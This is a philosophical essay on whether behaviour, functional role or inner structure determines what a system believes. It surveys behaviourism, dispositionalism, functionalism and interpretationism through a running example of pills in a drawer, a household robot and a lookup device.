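# Whether functional role or inner structure fixes what a system believes

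## What is in question when a system is said to believe something

A belief is the attitude of taking something to be the case. Philosophers use the word more broadly than most English speakers, who tend to keep it for religious faith or opinions they are unsure of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples the beliefs that people have heads, that it is the twenty-first century and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Nobody has more than a few of their beliefs in mind at once.

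To believe something is to take it to be true. People often attribute beliefs to other people, animals and machines, usually knowing very little about their inner workings. Philosophers disagree about whether these attributions describe a pattern in what the believer does or something inside the believer that produces the pattern. Those who hold the second view also disagree about what has to be inside.

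A belief attribution has the form "S believes that P", where S names the believer and P gives the content of the belief, which is what the believer takes to be so. Different attitudes can have the same content. One person may believe that it will rain, while another hopes so and a third doubts it. Belief differs from other attitudes in that its content ought to match the world. Someone who believes that a shop is open when it is shut has made a mistake, but someone who only wants it to be open has not.

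Suppose a visitor to a flat asks where the pills are and gets the same correct answer, "in the second drawer", from three sources. The first is a person who saw the pills go into the drawer that morning. The second is a household robot with a camera and a stored map of the flat that marks the pills at the position of the second drawer. The robot's speech program and the program that steers its arm both read this map. The third is a device with a keyboard and a list of questions and replies that somebody wrote in advance. The device finds the visitor's question in the list and prints the reply beside it.

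If somebody then moves the pills to the top drawer in plain view, the person changes her answer, and so does the robot once its camera picks up the change. The device goes on printing "in the second drawer" until someone edits its list. So an observer who cares only about behaviour need not treat the device like the other two. Longer lists make for harder cases. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a list so long that no conversation of a given length would expose the machine using it.

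People attribute beliefs largely to explain and predict what others do. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it. The explanation needs both the desire that motivates her and the belief that directs her to the fridge. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes a strategy for prediction in which the predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act accordingly. By his account, this works on people almost all the time, on most other mammals most of the time, and also on chess computers and, more modestly, thermostats.

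Belief attributions also guide trust and blame. A visitor who relies on the answer about the pills wants that answer to depend on where the pills are. A carer who hands over the wrong pills deserves some reproach even if she believed they were the right ones, and much more if she did not. Dennett mentions a man who watched somebody load a gun and later pleads that he did not know it was loaded. Hardly anyone accepts the excuse, because people are so sure he must have believed it was loaded.

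These uses may require different things of a believer. To predict the next answer about the pills, a visitor needs only a regularity, and the device with the list provides one as reliably as the person does, as long as nobody moves the pills. Explaining the answer by a belief seems to require that the belief helped cause it. Blaming the agent seems to require still more, namely that the agent could have consulted the belief before acting. Someone concerned with responsibility may therefore think that a theory of belief built around prediction counts too many systems as believers.

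### What makes an attribution true, and what supports it

Two questions about the robot are easy to confuse. The constitutive question is what it is for the robot to believe that the pills are in the second drawer. The evidential question is what would give an observer good reason to think that the robot believes this. "Its behaviour" is a sensible answer to the evidential question, and nearly everyone gives it, but the same answer to the constitutive question is a contested philosophical theory.

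Hilary Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), drew the distinction while discussing pain. He argued that the way people verify that something has a property A has "precious little to do with what the property A is", so the fact that people recognise pain in others by their behaviour does not show that pain is a disposition to behave. People can tell that a stove is hot without measuring the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, even though heat is that energy. The energy need only explain the signs by which people tell hot things from cold. Similarly, if pain or belief is a state of an organism's inner organization, that state must explain the behaviour by which people recognise it.

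The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes a loose attitude, which demands behavioural evidence for every claim about a mind, from the strict doctrine, and finds nothing exciting in the attitude. It describes the step from "behaviour warrants the attribution of belief" to "believing consists in behaviour" as short and in some ways appealing. Children learn the word "believe" from cases in which people behave in certain ways, so the behaviour can look like the whole of what the word means. Behaviourist philosophers also relied on the logical positivists' thesis that the meaning of a scientific statement lies in the observations that would verify it. Without that thesis, the step needs another argument.

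Block makes a parallel point about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. If the test is a way of measuring intelligence, its results can be wrong. But if intelligence is defined as passing the test, it makes no sense to ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for some extraneous reason. Block accepts that people normally judge intelligence by a system's capacity to respond to what it receives, but he adds that the ordinary concept of intelligence allows for such capacities to be misleading.

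Even a perfect match between behaviour and belief would leave open the question of what belief consists in. In *AI Wellbeing*, a paper on whether artificial systems can fare well or badly, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) borrow a relevant distinction from the philosopher William Child. Some hold that believing consists in being interpretable as a believer. Others hold only that something is a believer if and only if it is interpretable as one. If the weaker claim is true, an observer can infer belief from behaviour without ever going wrong, but the claim does not specify what belief is.

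Both questions arise again when somebody opens the robot. Dennett imagines a speaker who insists that believing there is milk in the fridge must consist in the brain being in a particular physical state, so that good enough physiology could show whether a person believed it even if the person kept silent or lied. On this view, belief is like infection with a virus, an internal fact that outsiders can guess reliably. An engineer who held this view, and who found neither a map in the robot nor anything that functioned as one, would stop saying that the robot had the belief, however well it had answered. For someone who identifies the belief with the robot's tendencies to answer and act, the discovery matters only if it changes their prediction of what the robot would do.

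### The main answers

Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known description of belief as a pattern of tendencies in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A man who believes that the ice is dangerously thin tends to say so, agree when others say it, draw conclusions from it, skate warily, shudder and dwell on possible disasters. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have a characteristic pattern of such dispositions, whatever produces it. Strict behaviourists include only actual and possible outward behaviour in the pattern. Ryle's own list does not fit easily within this limit, because it includes feelings and imaginings.

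In 1950 Alan Turing proposed his test as a replacement for the question whether machines can think. Many readers have taken it as a behavioural definition of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) finds a different idea in the same paper, that thoughts are states of a system defined by their role in producing further states and replies. Functionalists, who developed that idea from the 1960s, hold that a mental state is whatever state plays a certain functional role, which consists of typical causes and effects, including effects on other inner states. Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, and David Lewis later showed how to define all the mental states of a psychological theory together by their roles. The belief that there are pills in the drawer, for example, would typically arise from seeing them there, and would combine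 with a wish for a pill to make someone reach for one.

Jerry Fodor, himself a functionalist, held that a stored representation plays this role, and that the representation is a sentence in an innate "language of thought". Representationalists in general say that to believe something is to have an inner representation with that content playing the right role. Storage alone is not enough, so a photograph of the open drawer on the robot's disk would give it no belief about the pills if none of its programs ever used the picture in answering, reasoning or planning.

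Interpretationists such as Dennett and Donald Davidson return to outward behaviour, holding that a system has the beliefs that the best rationalizing account of its behaviour attributes to it. Dennett concluded in 1981 that anything whose behaviour can be predicted in this way, reliably and in quantity, is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The same year, Block defended an opposing doctrine he called psychologism, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. His subject was intelligence, in the sense of possessing thought or reason at all, so applying his conclusion to particular beliefs takes a further argument.

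Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini order theories of belief by how much they demand of the believer's internal structure. Dispositionalism and interpretationism demand the least, and representationalism the most. The families overlap. Fodor and Dennett both describe belief partly by its causal role, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief suggests that dispositionalists can count as functionalists who define a state only by its effects, not its causes. On this view, how the robot came to have its tendencies concerning the second drawer doesn't affect whether it believes the pills are there. All these philosophers assume that some belief attributions are true. Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland deny this, and expect a mature neuroscience to drop belief as chemistry dropped phlogiston.

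### What "inner structure" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism defines it as the doctrine that whether a state is mental does not depend on its "internal constitution". Functional roles are still partly internal, because they include how inner states affect one another. "Inner structure" has at least three senses here, and functionalists consider only some of them irrelevant.

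It can mean causal organization, the pattern of what affects what inside the system. In the robot, the camera alters the map, and the map steers both speech and the arm. Block's *What Is Functionalism?* (2007) illustrates the idea with engine parts. Anything that lifts valves in a suitably organized engine is a valve-lifter, whereas a camshaft is one kind of device that does this.

Inner structure can also mean the format of a system's representations. Another robot might record the same facts about the flat in a list of sentences. If somebody pushes the chest of drawers across the room, the robot with a map only has to move the chest on the map, and the distances from the pills to the bed and the door change too. The robot with sentences has to infer each new distance. But a sentence can record that the pills are in one of the drawers without specifying which, and this is harder to do on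 a map. The Stanford entry on belief makes the same comparison, using the example of mountains, rivers and lakes, as part of a debate over which format human beliefs have.

Finally, the phrase can mean physical material, such as neurons or silicon. Identity theorists hold that each type of mental state is a particular type of neural state. Putnam objected that this requires every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, to share a single physical-chemical state that is absent from every creature that cannot feel pain. The same would have to hold for every other mental state, so the theory would be false if hunger had different chemistry in mammals and octopuses. Functionalists concluded that material matters only insofar as it supports the right causal organization.

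Their interest in that organization separates functionalists from behaviourists, and Block names two differences. First, functionalists take a belief to be a real state that causes the answer about the pills. Ryle denied that having a disposition means being in a particular state. On his account, a brittle glass is one that breaks easily, and its brittleness is not a separate thing that causes the breaking. Second, functionalists define each mental state partly by its relations to others, so believing it will rain leads to taking an umbrella only in someone who wants to stay dry. Functionalism therefore allows two systems to behave alike in every possible circumstance and still differ in their mental states. If somebody extended the device's list until its replies always matched the robot's, a functionalist could still deny that the device has the belief, on the ground that no state in it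 arises from information about the drawer and feeds into inference and action. She would not need to mention maps, sentences or silicon.

The contrast between functional role and inner structure is therefore largely a contrast between kinds of inner fact. It also leaves open how closely causal organization has to match. Block imagines Martians who behave just as humans do but whose underlying psychological mechanisms are very different. The difference might be like that between a reasoning program that applies its rules directly to English sentences and one that first translates the sentences into an artificial logical language. He says it would be crude human chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent for that reason. Anyone who thinks that processing matters must then say which differences in processing count. Block answers that the right kind of processing has a certain "richness",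 perhaps connected with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he cannot say much more about it.

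## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

A woman who saw the pills go into the second drawer goes on believing that they are there while she cooks, sleeps or thinks about something else. Ryle's explanation is that believing is neither an activity nor an event. It is a matter of what she would do, say and feel if certain things happened, for example:

- If a visitor asks where the pills are, she says "in the second drawer".
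- If someone tells the visitor that they are in the kitchen, she objects.
- If she wants a pill, she opens the second drawer.
- If she hears that the drawer has jammed, she concludes that nobody can get at the pills.
- If she opens the drawer and finds it empty, she is surprised.
- If someone is about to give the chest of drawers away, she takes the pills out first.

A belief involves too many dispositions to list in full. Ryle grouped "believe" with "greedy", which describes a tendency to do many different things, rather than with "cigarette-smoker", which describes a tendency to do one kind of thing. In *Dispositionalism and Realism*, Brice Bantegnie (2026) calls a belief a multi-track disposition, meaning one composed of many separate dispositions.

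No single item on the list is enough for belief. In *The Concept of Mind* Ryle mentions a parrot that squawks "Socrates is mortal" just after somebody has stated premises that imply it, and a boy who happens to make a legal knight's move before he has heard the rules of chess. The boy knows how to play once he normally makes the permitted moves, avoids the forbidden ones and protests when his opponent breaks the rules. A spectator may see no difference between a lucky move and an informed one. Ryle held that the difference lies in what else the boy does and would do, rather than in a hidden performance in his head.

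Ryle compared the search for such hidden performances to the mistake of a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and offices, and then asks where the University is. The University is the way everything he has seen is organized. In the same way, someone who knew everything the woman would do, say and feel about the pills, and then asked where her belief was, would be looking for an extra item that does not exist.

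### Three objections to a purely behavioural account

Strict behaviourists count only outward behaviour, so they have to drop the conclusion and the surprise from the list of dispositions. Block collects three standard objections to behaviourist analyses of belief, desire and pain, and considers them decisive.

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach devised the most influential one. Applied to the pills, it runs as follows:

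1. A behaviourist definition of the belief must specify what the believer would do in various circumstances, without using mental terms.
2. What a believer would do depends on what else she believes and wants.
3. So any conditional that is true of everyone with the belief must mention other beliefs and desires.
4. Therefore no behaviourist definition of the belief is possible.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which is hard to deny. In Block's illustration, someone who wants an ice cream cone will take the one in front of her only if she knows what it is and does not suspect a joke involving axle grease. In the list above, the woman opens the drawer if she "wants a pill", which is a mental term. Without it the conditional is false, since she usually leaves the drawer shut. Defining the want by behaviour does not help, because what the want leads her to do depends in turn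 on where she believes the pills are.

The objection shows that the behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for the belief. If the woman believes the pills are in the drawer but fears the visitor will steal them, she says "in the kitchen". If she thinks somebody has thrown them away but wants above all to hide this, she may say and do everything she would if she believed they were in the drawer.

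In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) imagined an extreme case of such concealment, a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when in pain, though they admit to the pain in pleasant voices. After millions of years, their children are born speaking the language and sharing the ideology, so even the infants don't cry. Putnam then imagined "super-super-spartans", who pretend not to know what pain is. One of them may think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, but he never does.

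If pain were a disposition to behave in certain ways, anything in pain would have that disposition. The super-super-spartans are in pain but lack that disposition, so if the story is coherent, pain is not a disposition to behave. Their case shows only that the behaviour is not necessary for pain. Block adds the case of perfect pretenders, who feel no pain but behave exactly as if they did, which shows that the behaviour is not sufficient for pain either.

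A behaviourist may reply that the story is empty, because nobody could distinguish a super-super-spartan from someone who really feels nothing. Putnam answers that other evidence could distinguish them even though overt behaviour could not. Scientists might discover waves from human brains that can be decoded into people's unspoken thoughts, and then find that the same decoding works on the super-super-spartans. Since coherent English is very unlikely to come out by chance, this would be good evidence of what they were thinking. Putnam allows that later findings could overturn this evidence, for example if a new kind of wave decoded into gloating about how the first kind had fooled the investigators.

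The story is less effective against behaviourism about belief, because concealing a belief usually requires behaviour that fits it. A woman who wants nobody to find the pills steers visitors away from the chest of drawers, which she would not do if she thought the pills were in the kitchen. A behaviourist who considers enough circumstances may therefore always find some difference between her and a non-believer. But the difference will depend on what she wants, so he still has to answer Chisholm and Geach.

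The third objection is that a completely paralysed woman can believe that the pills are in the drawer, even though she would not answer, point or open it whatever happened. The same is true of a brain kept alive in a vat. These cases show that such behaviour is not necessary for belief, but they leave open whether it is sufficient.

### Capacities in place of dispositions

Block wanted to find the best behavioural account of intelligence before attacking it. He began with the proposal that conversational intelligence is the disposition to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The standard objections show that this disposition is not necessary, since an intelligent being might be paralysed, or might think it wise to play dumb. Block repaired the proposal by replacing "disposition" with "capacity". To a first approximation, he specifies them with two kinds of conditional:

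- **Disposition:** if input *i* occurs, the system produces output *o*.
- **Capacity:** if the system is in internal state *s* and input *i* occurs, it produces output *o*.

In people, *s* would include suitable beliefs and desires and working organs of speech, while in a machine it might consist only of having unbroken fuses. Block lets the behaviourist describe *s* in physiological or functional terms, so that the definition contains no mental words. He knows some readers will think that a view which allows this is no longer behaviourism, but he is happy to allow it because he goes on to argue that even the capacity is not sufficient for intelligence.

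The change answers all three objections in the case of intelligence. The paralysed thinker and the one who plays dumb both keep the capacity to respond sensibly. Odd combinations of beliefs and desires can stop an intelligent being from responding sensibly, but they do not destroy the capacity. And it seems that a perfect pretender, able to pretend to be intelligent whatever anyone said to it, would have to be intelligent.

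This last point has no counterpart for belief. A woman who thinks the pills are in the kitchen can say they are in the chest of drawers, argue for it and go to it, and she would do so if she wanted to mislead someone. So she has the capacity to behave as if she believed they were there, as almost anyone does. A behaviourist could require that *s* exclude any wish to deceive, but it is hard to see how he could identify the right physiological states without first knowing which ones accompany sincerity. Ryle classed "know" with words for capacities and "believe" with words for tendencies.

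Block admits that it is odd to accept a behavioural account of intelligence but reject one of belief. Intelligence plausibly consists in having beliefs, desires and other states that change one another in certain ways. If so, behaviourism about intelligence fails along with behaviourism about belief. Block suggests that computer scientists of the time overlooked the oddity because they wanted machines to reason and solve problems, and were not interested in machines that believe or desire.

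### Adding experience and inference

Present-day dispositionalists mostly accept the point about other mental states and revise their theory accordingly. Bantegnie calls the attempt to define belief without mental terms a dead end and defends a "non-reductive" dispositionalism, whose conditionals may mention wants and other beliefs. This version gives up on explaining the mental in non-mental terms, but the list about the pills then needs no change.

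Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, describes a fuller version, which he calls liberal dispositionalism. His example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Believing this includes behavioural dispositions, such as saying so and refusing to wear them. It also includes phenomenal dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as revulsion at the sight of a pair, and cognitive dispositions to enter further mental states, such as a lower opinion of a friend who wears them. Schwitzgebel proposes to define the cognitive states all together, using a method of Lewis's, so that only behaviour and experience remain as undefined terms.

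All these dispositions hold only when other things are equal. A woman might wear plaid dungarees to put off a suitor, and Schwitzgebel counts her tendency to do so as part of believing that they are hideous. He thus treats cases like those of Chisholm and Geach as further details of the pattern. The additions also help with the other objections. The paralysed woman still has the experiences and draws the conclusions, and her paralysis excuses the missing behaviour. Someone who merely acts the part of a believer lacks the believer's private thoughts.

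Schwitzgebel's "superficialism" about a property is the view that whether something has the property depends entirely on easily observed facts rather than deeper ones. A superficialist about cats might accept a robot as a cat if it looked and acted enough like one. Schwitzgebel uses "depends" to mean that the surface facts make it the case that the thing has the property, not just that the two always go together.

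Behaviourists and interpretationists are superficialists about belief. Schwitzgebel illustrates their position with a figure made of solid, undifferentiated balsa wood. On their view, if the figure would always outwardly act and react just like a person who finds plaid dungarees hideous, then it believes that they are hideous. Such a figure is physically impossible, but the claim concerns what the concept of belief allows. Schwitzgebel himself, however, holds that something with no conscious experience could at best be a borderline believer. To be more than that, the figure would need feelings as well as the right behaviour.

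Schwitzgebel appeals to intuitions about two imagined creatures. The first is an alien whose internal architecture is as different as possible from a human's. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils in horror and utters a sentence in its own language that combines its word for them with its word for things that repel it. It would not buy a pair except as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most people, Schwitzgebel suggests, would say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. The second creature's architecture is as close as possible to a human's, but it has no tendency to avoid, criticise or dislike plaid dungarees. It seems wrong to say that this creature finds them hideous.

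Schwitzgebel also considers cases in which someone has some of the dispositions but lacks others. If someone behaved as though she hated dungarees but felt delight on seeing them, or only ever heard the sound of a trumpet, people would hesitate to attribute the belief to her. He takes this as evidence that ordinary judgments follow the whole pattern. However, the alien has humanlike experiences and inferences by stipulation, so intuitions about it give little support to purely behavioural theories.

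Counting inferences among the dispositions brings the account close to functionalism, since an inference is an effect of one mental state on another. Schwitzgebel still departs somewhat from functionalism by excluding "low-level functional architecture" from what makes something a believer. He also requires no particular causal history, except where the dispositions themselves depend on one.

Suppose that, unlike the household robot with its single map, another robot has one map for speech and another for its arm, and copies every change between them so reliably that they never differ. The two robots answer, act and infer alike. For Schwitzgebel, they would be equally good candidates for belief if they also had the same experiences or both had none. A functionalist who takes a belief to be a single state that causes both the answer and the arm's movement could still treat them differently.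 A functionalist who requires only that something inside the robot play the role, whether one map or two, would agree with Schwitzgebel. Liberal dispositionalism is therefore very close to a functionalism that ignores fine detail. Schwitzgebel acknowledges a "metaphysical rabbit-hole" here but does not pursue the issue.

The additions also make the word "superficial" somewhat less apt, because an onlooker cannot readily observe a conclusion that someone draws in silence. An engineer might have to open a robot to find out whether it draws conclusions that it never voices or acts on.

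### The argument from "schmelief"

Schwitzgebel's other main argument concerns what the word "belief" is for. People care what their friends believe because they care how those friends will act, feel and reason, and they care about the underlying architecture only insofar as it supports these things. He imagines people who have ordinary human dispositions but a different deep architecture, and whose states are called "schmeliefs" instead of beliefs. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan, who has the different architecture, schmelieves it. Speakers would soon want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and Schwitzgebel offers "lululieve". He argues that it would be more useful than the other two words, partly because speakers could apply it to new acquaintances without knowing their architecture. He concludes that this is what people meant, "or should have meant",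 by "belief" all along.

The two halves of that conclusion need different support. If people care about the shared pattern, it follows fairly directly that they should use "belief" for it. But the usefulness of that meaning alone does not establish that the word already has it. Putnam's discussion of polio illustrates the difference. Doctors first identified the disease by its symptoms. When they discovered the virus, they said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. A word for everyone with the symptoms would have been useful in hospitals, but "polio" did not have that meaning.

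Schwitzgebel's setup of the example gives a partial answer. Cases with and without the virus are likely to differ in other ways, such as whether the illness spreads, so doctors have a reason to care about the cause. Trina and Jordan do not differ in anything they would do, feel or infer, so it is hard to say what purpose a narrower word would serve, except for people studying how brains work.

The argument shows only that one unfamiliar architecture should not disqualify Jordan. Block answers a similar challenge, about the invented word "shmintelligence", by saying that his machine's processing is too simple, not merely different. Someone could likewise accept Jordan as a believer and still hold that some ways of producing the right dispositions are too simple to count as believing.

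### Whether beliefs of this kind are real

If believing is only fitting a pattern, beliefs may seem less real than the states that cause behaviour. Krzysztof Posłajko (2026) accepts something like this in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*. He thinks that many belief attributions are true, but that beliefs form no natural kind and do not cause actions. He compares beliefs to heads of state. Many people are heads of state, and diplomats have good reason to use the category. But some are ceremonial figures and others are near-dictators, and they have little of interest in common beyond meeting the definition.

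Posłajko argues that ordinary people attribute beliefs on the basis of behaviour, then mistakenly infer that a stored inner state causes that behaviour. His main evidence is that people say things like "she left because she believed it was late". Schwitzgebel replies that we also say a glass broke "because it was fragile", which explains the break by a disposition without naming any inner state. Posłajko prefers the causal reading because it is simpler, but concedes that there is no quick argument on either side. The glass example does at least show that the word "because" is not enough to establish that people have an inner cause in mind.

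Bantegnie objects that Posłajko's conclusion would then be eliminativism. If the concept of belief includes an inner cause, and there is no such cause, belief attributions should be false. Posłajko answers that the criteria for applying the word are superficial, and that people err only in what they go on to infer. This lets the attributions be true, but it commits him to agreeing with dispositionalists about when they are true. He says that, judged by those criteria alone, a dispositional analysis would be "mostly on track".

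Bantegnie also denies that dispositions are unreal simply because they are dispositions, and he proposes two ways to test whether beliefs are real. Psychologists could study whether the dispositions that make up a belief occur together in a lawlike way, so that people who would say that the pills are in the drawer generally also look for them there. Neuroscientists could study whether the same underlying property produces the dispositions in all believers. A positive result from either test would be enough to show that beliefs are real.

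Posłajko welcomes both suggestions and places the resulting views on a spectrum between realism and anti-realism. A pattern with a common underlying basis would make beliefs unequivocally real, while lawlike clustering alone would put them somewhere in the middle. He thinks there is little evidence for either, partly because of an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright. Someone who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to bathe or plunge in joyfully, depending on what she likes. He argues that very little therefore follows about a person from her having this belief.

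Chisholm and Geach used this fact against behaviourists, but it has less force here. It shows that a belief taken alone predicts little. Combined with a known dislike of cold water, the belief that the sea is cold predicts a good deal, and a dispositionalist who allows mental terms into the conditionals can include such combinations in the pattern. How reliably the parts of the pattern go together is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how often people say one thing and do another.

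Posłajko and Schwitzgebel also differ over how much of the pattern a robot would need. Posłajko wants to be able to say that some systems only seem to believe things. As a superficialist he cannot appeal to what is inside them, so he requires more dispositions. A robot that answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers and acts on them to reach goals set by somebody else is, in his words, "basically a mix of a chatbot and a Roomba". To believe anything, it would also need motivations and plans of its own. By that standard the household robot has no beliefs, however well it keeps track of the pills. Posłajko contrasts this standard with a weaker one he finds in Schwitzgebel, but Schwitzgebel's weaker standard is for "belief\*", a substitute notion he introduces for machines that leaves experience out. Schwitzgebel requires experience for belief in the full sense, but not independent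 plans.

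## Belief as what the best interpretation assigns

A list of dispositions does not explain why these tendencies, rather than others, make up one belief. Saying "in the second drawer", opening that drawer for a pill and taking the pills out before the chest goes to a new owner have little in common as movements. Interpretationists hold that these actions belong together because each makes sense for someone who believes the pills are there and wants what the woman wants. They accept Chisholm and Geach's point about desires, so they assign beliefs and desires together, looking for the assignment that makes the best sense of the behaviour as a whole.

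### Three ways to predict

Dennett compares three ways of predicting what something will do. In the "physical stance", we use what a thing is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the "design stance", we assume that a thing will do what it was designed to do. This lets almost anyone predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. But if someone has pumped the clock full of liquid helium, we need the physical stance to predict what it will do.

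The "intentional stance" sets aside the design too. Applied to the woman and her pills, it has four steps:

1. Treat her as a rational agent.
2. Work out what she ought to believe. Dennett's rule is to attribute all the truths that bear on her interests and that her experience has made available. She saw the pills go into the second drawer and often needs them, so she believes they are there. She could also have counted the scratches on the drawer, but she had no interest in them, so the predictor attributes no belief about their number.
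3. Work out what she ought to want. The predictor starts with basic desires such as comfort and the absence of pain, then adds desires for whatever she thinks will satisfy them. If she has a headache, she wants a pill.
4. Predict that she will act to get what she wants in light of what she believes. She will open the second drawer.

The rule in step 2 yields only true beliefs, so the predictor has to add false ones by tracing how each error arose. If the woman's son moved the pills while she was out, her false belief that they are in the second drawer comes from her true belief that she saw them go in. The predictor also starts by assuming that the person is perfectly rational and relaxes that assumption when the person's behaviour requires it.

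Dennett takes all this to explain what belief is, as well as how people detect it. On his view, to believe something is to be a system whose behavior can be predicted reliably from the intentional stance, and to which the most predictive interpretation assigns that belief. Robert Nozick objected that this seems to make belief depend on the predictor's limitations. He imagined Martians clever enough to predict every human movement from physics alone. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict people than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat, so from their point of view people would apparently not be believers.

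Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict the exact motions of his fingers and vocal cords. Countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way. Martians who did not see this would have missed a real pattern. In a second story, a human and a Martian hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, telling her husband to bring wine when he comes home with his boss. Both predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian has to calculate, among much else, how the car will slow down at a distant junction and so avoid a collision. The human makes her prediction without knowing about the junction, and her success would look like magic to a Martian who lacked the concept of belief.

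### When a pattern is real

These stories show how useful belief attributions are, but a useful description might still be a fiction. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) addresses this by proposing a test of when a pattern is real. Dennett printed frames of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form five black bars, and let a computer flip some of the dots at random. Describing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. By his test, a pattern is real if some shorter description of the data exists, whether or not anyone can find it.

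Suppose nine of the 900 dots in a frame are wrong. Ten bits are enough to specify each position, so listing the exceptions takes 90 bits, and the rule for the bars adds only a little. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing all 225 positions takes 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 needed to describe the frame dot by dot. But a code that uses the proportion of errors needs only about 730 bits, so the bars are still a real pattern. If each dot has an even chance of being wrong, no code averages fewer than 900 bits, so the bars are no longer a real pattern.

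Dennett connects patterns of dots with minds through John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off or stays off. Anyone who knows this rule and the current state of the grid can predict every later state perfectly. A large enough configuration, of perhaps ten trillion cells, could run a chess program. Someone who knew this could predict the program's next move by asking what a good player would do, instead of calculating trillions of cells through many thousands of ticks. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly, but she would need far less calculation.

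A pattern that is real in this sense need not be produced by a matching pattern. Fodor expects the order in people's behaviour to come from similarly ordered structures in the brain. Dennett thinks it may instead be the combined effect of many small processes that do not resemble it. He illustrates this with another set of frames, which started as blurred clusters of dots. A program repeatedly picked three dots in a column and gave all three the colour that most of them had, until fairly sharp bars appeared. These frames differ slightly from the earlier ones at the edges of the bars, but the same short description works for both sets for many purposes.

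### Interpreting from scratch

Dennett's predictor usually understands what the person says, but Davidson asked how an interpreter could begin without knowing either what a speaker's words mean or what she believes. He called this task radical interpretation. According to Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, the interpreter's evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, or prefers true, and in what circumstances. Whether she holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what she believes. Davidson (1974) points out in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* that the interpreter therefore has to work out both at once.

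His solution is to hold belief constant while working out meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives the example of a speaker who says "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. The interpreter assumes she believes it is raining, as anyone in her place would, and guesses that the sentence is true if and only if it is raining. The interpreter then checks the guess on other days and against other sentences containing the same words.

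The assumption applies the "principle of charity", by which an interpreter makes the speaker as intelligible as possible, as a rational agent whose attitudes are broadly like the interpreter's own. Sometimes this means attributing an error. When the son has moved the pills and his mother says "in the second drawer", it makes more sense to attribute a false belief to her than to suppose she means something unusual by "second". Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, stress that Davidson considers charity constitutive of interpretation, not optional. Davidson also held that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about what a speaker believes.

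Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter much more to start from. His interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including his history, the particles in his brain and what would happen to him under other conditions. From these facts the interpreter must derive Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis uses this interpreter to ask how physical facts determine mental ones, not how anyone could derive them in practice. He assumes that two Karls with exactly the same physical facts could not differ in their attitudes.

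He lists six constraints on a solution, two of which matter most for belief and desire. His version of charity requires that Karl's beliefs be roughly those that the interpreter's own way of learning would produce from Karl's evidence, and that Karl's desires rest on basic values much like the interpreter's. The rationalization principle requires that Karl's attitudes give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, his action should have the highest expected utility of those open to him. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values Karl puts on its possible results, each multiplied by his confidence that it will come about.

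The other four constraints concern language. Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating his speech as one more kind of behaviour, and then work out what his words mean. He thinks the method he draws from Davidson's work relies too heavily on language and neglects beliefs that show in other behaviour. Charity and rationalization relate Karl's attitudes to his evidence, his actions and one another. Neither requires a map or a sentence in Karl's brain, although Lewis's interpreter can see everything there.

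### Two readings of one person

Two assignments of belief and desire can fit the same choices. Suppose the woman's pills are in either the second drawer or the top one, she has time to open only one, and she opens the second. On a "confident" reading, she is fairly sure the pills are in the second drawer and does not care where she finds them. On a "fussy" reading, she has no idea which drawer they are in, but finding them in the second is worth four times as much to her as finding them in the top one.

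| | Confident reading | Fussy reading |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in second drawer / top drawer | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Value of finding the pills in second / top | 10 / 10 | 16 / 4 |
| Expected utility of opening second / top | 8 / 2 | 8 / 2 |

New evidence does not distinguish the two readings. Suppose a visitor says he saw the pills in the top drawer, and she considers this remark three times as likely if the pills are in the top drawer as if they are in the second. On the confident reading, her odds in favour of the second drawer drop from 4:1 to 4:3. On the fussy reading, they drop from 1:1 to 1:3, but the second drawer still offers four times the value, so the expected utilities are also 4:3. Her choice depends only on the product of confidence and value, so an interpreter can lower one and raise the other to match.

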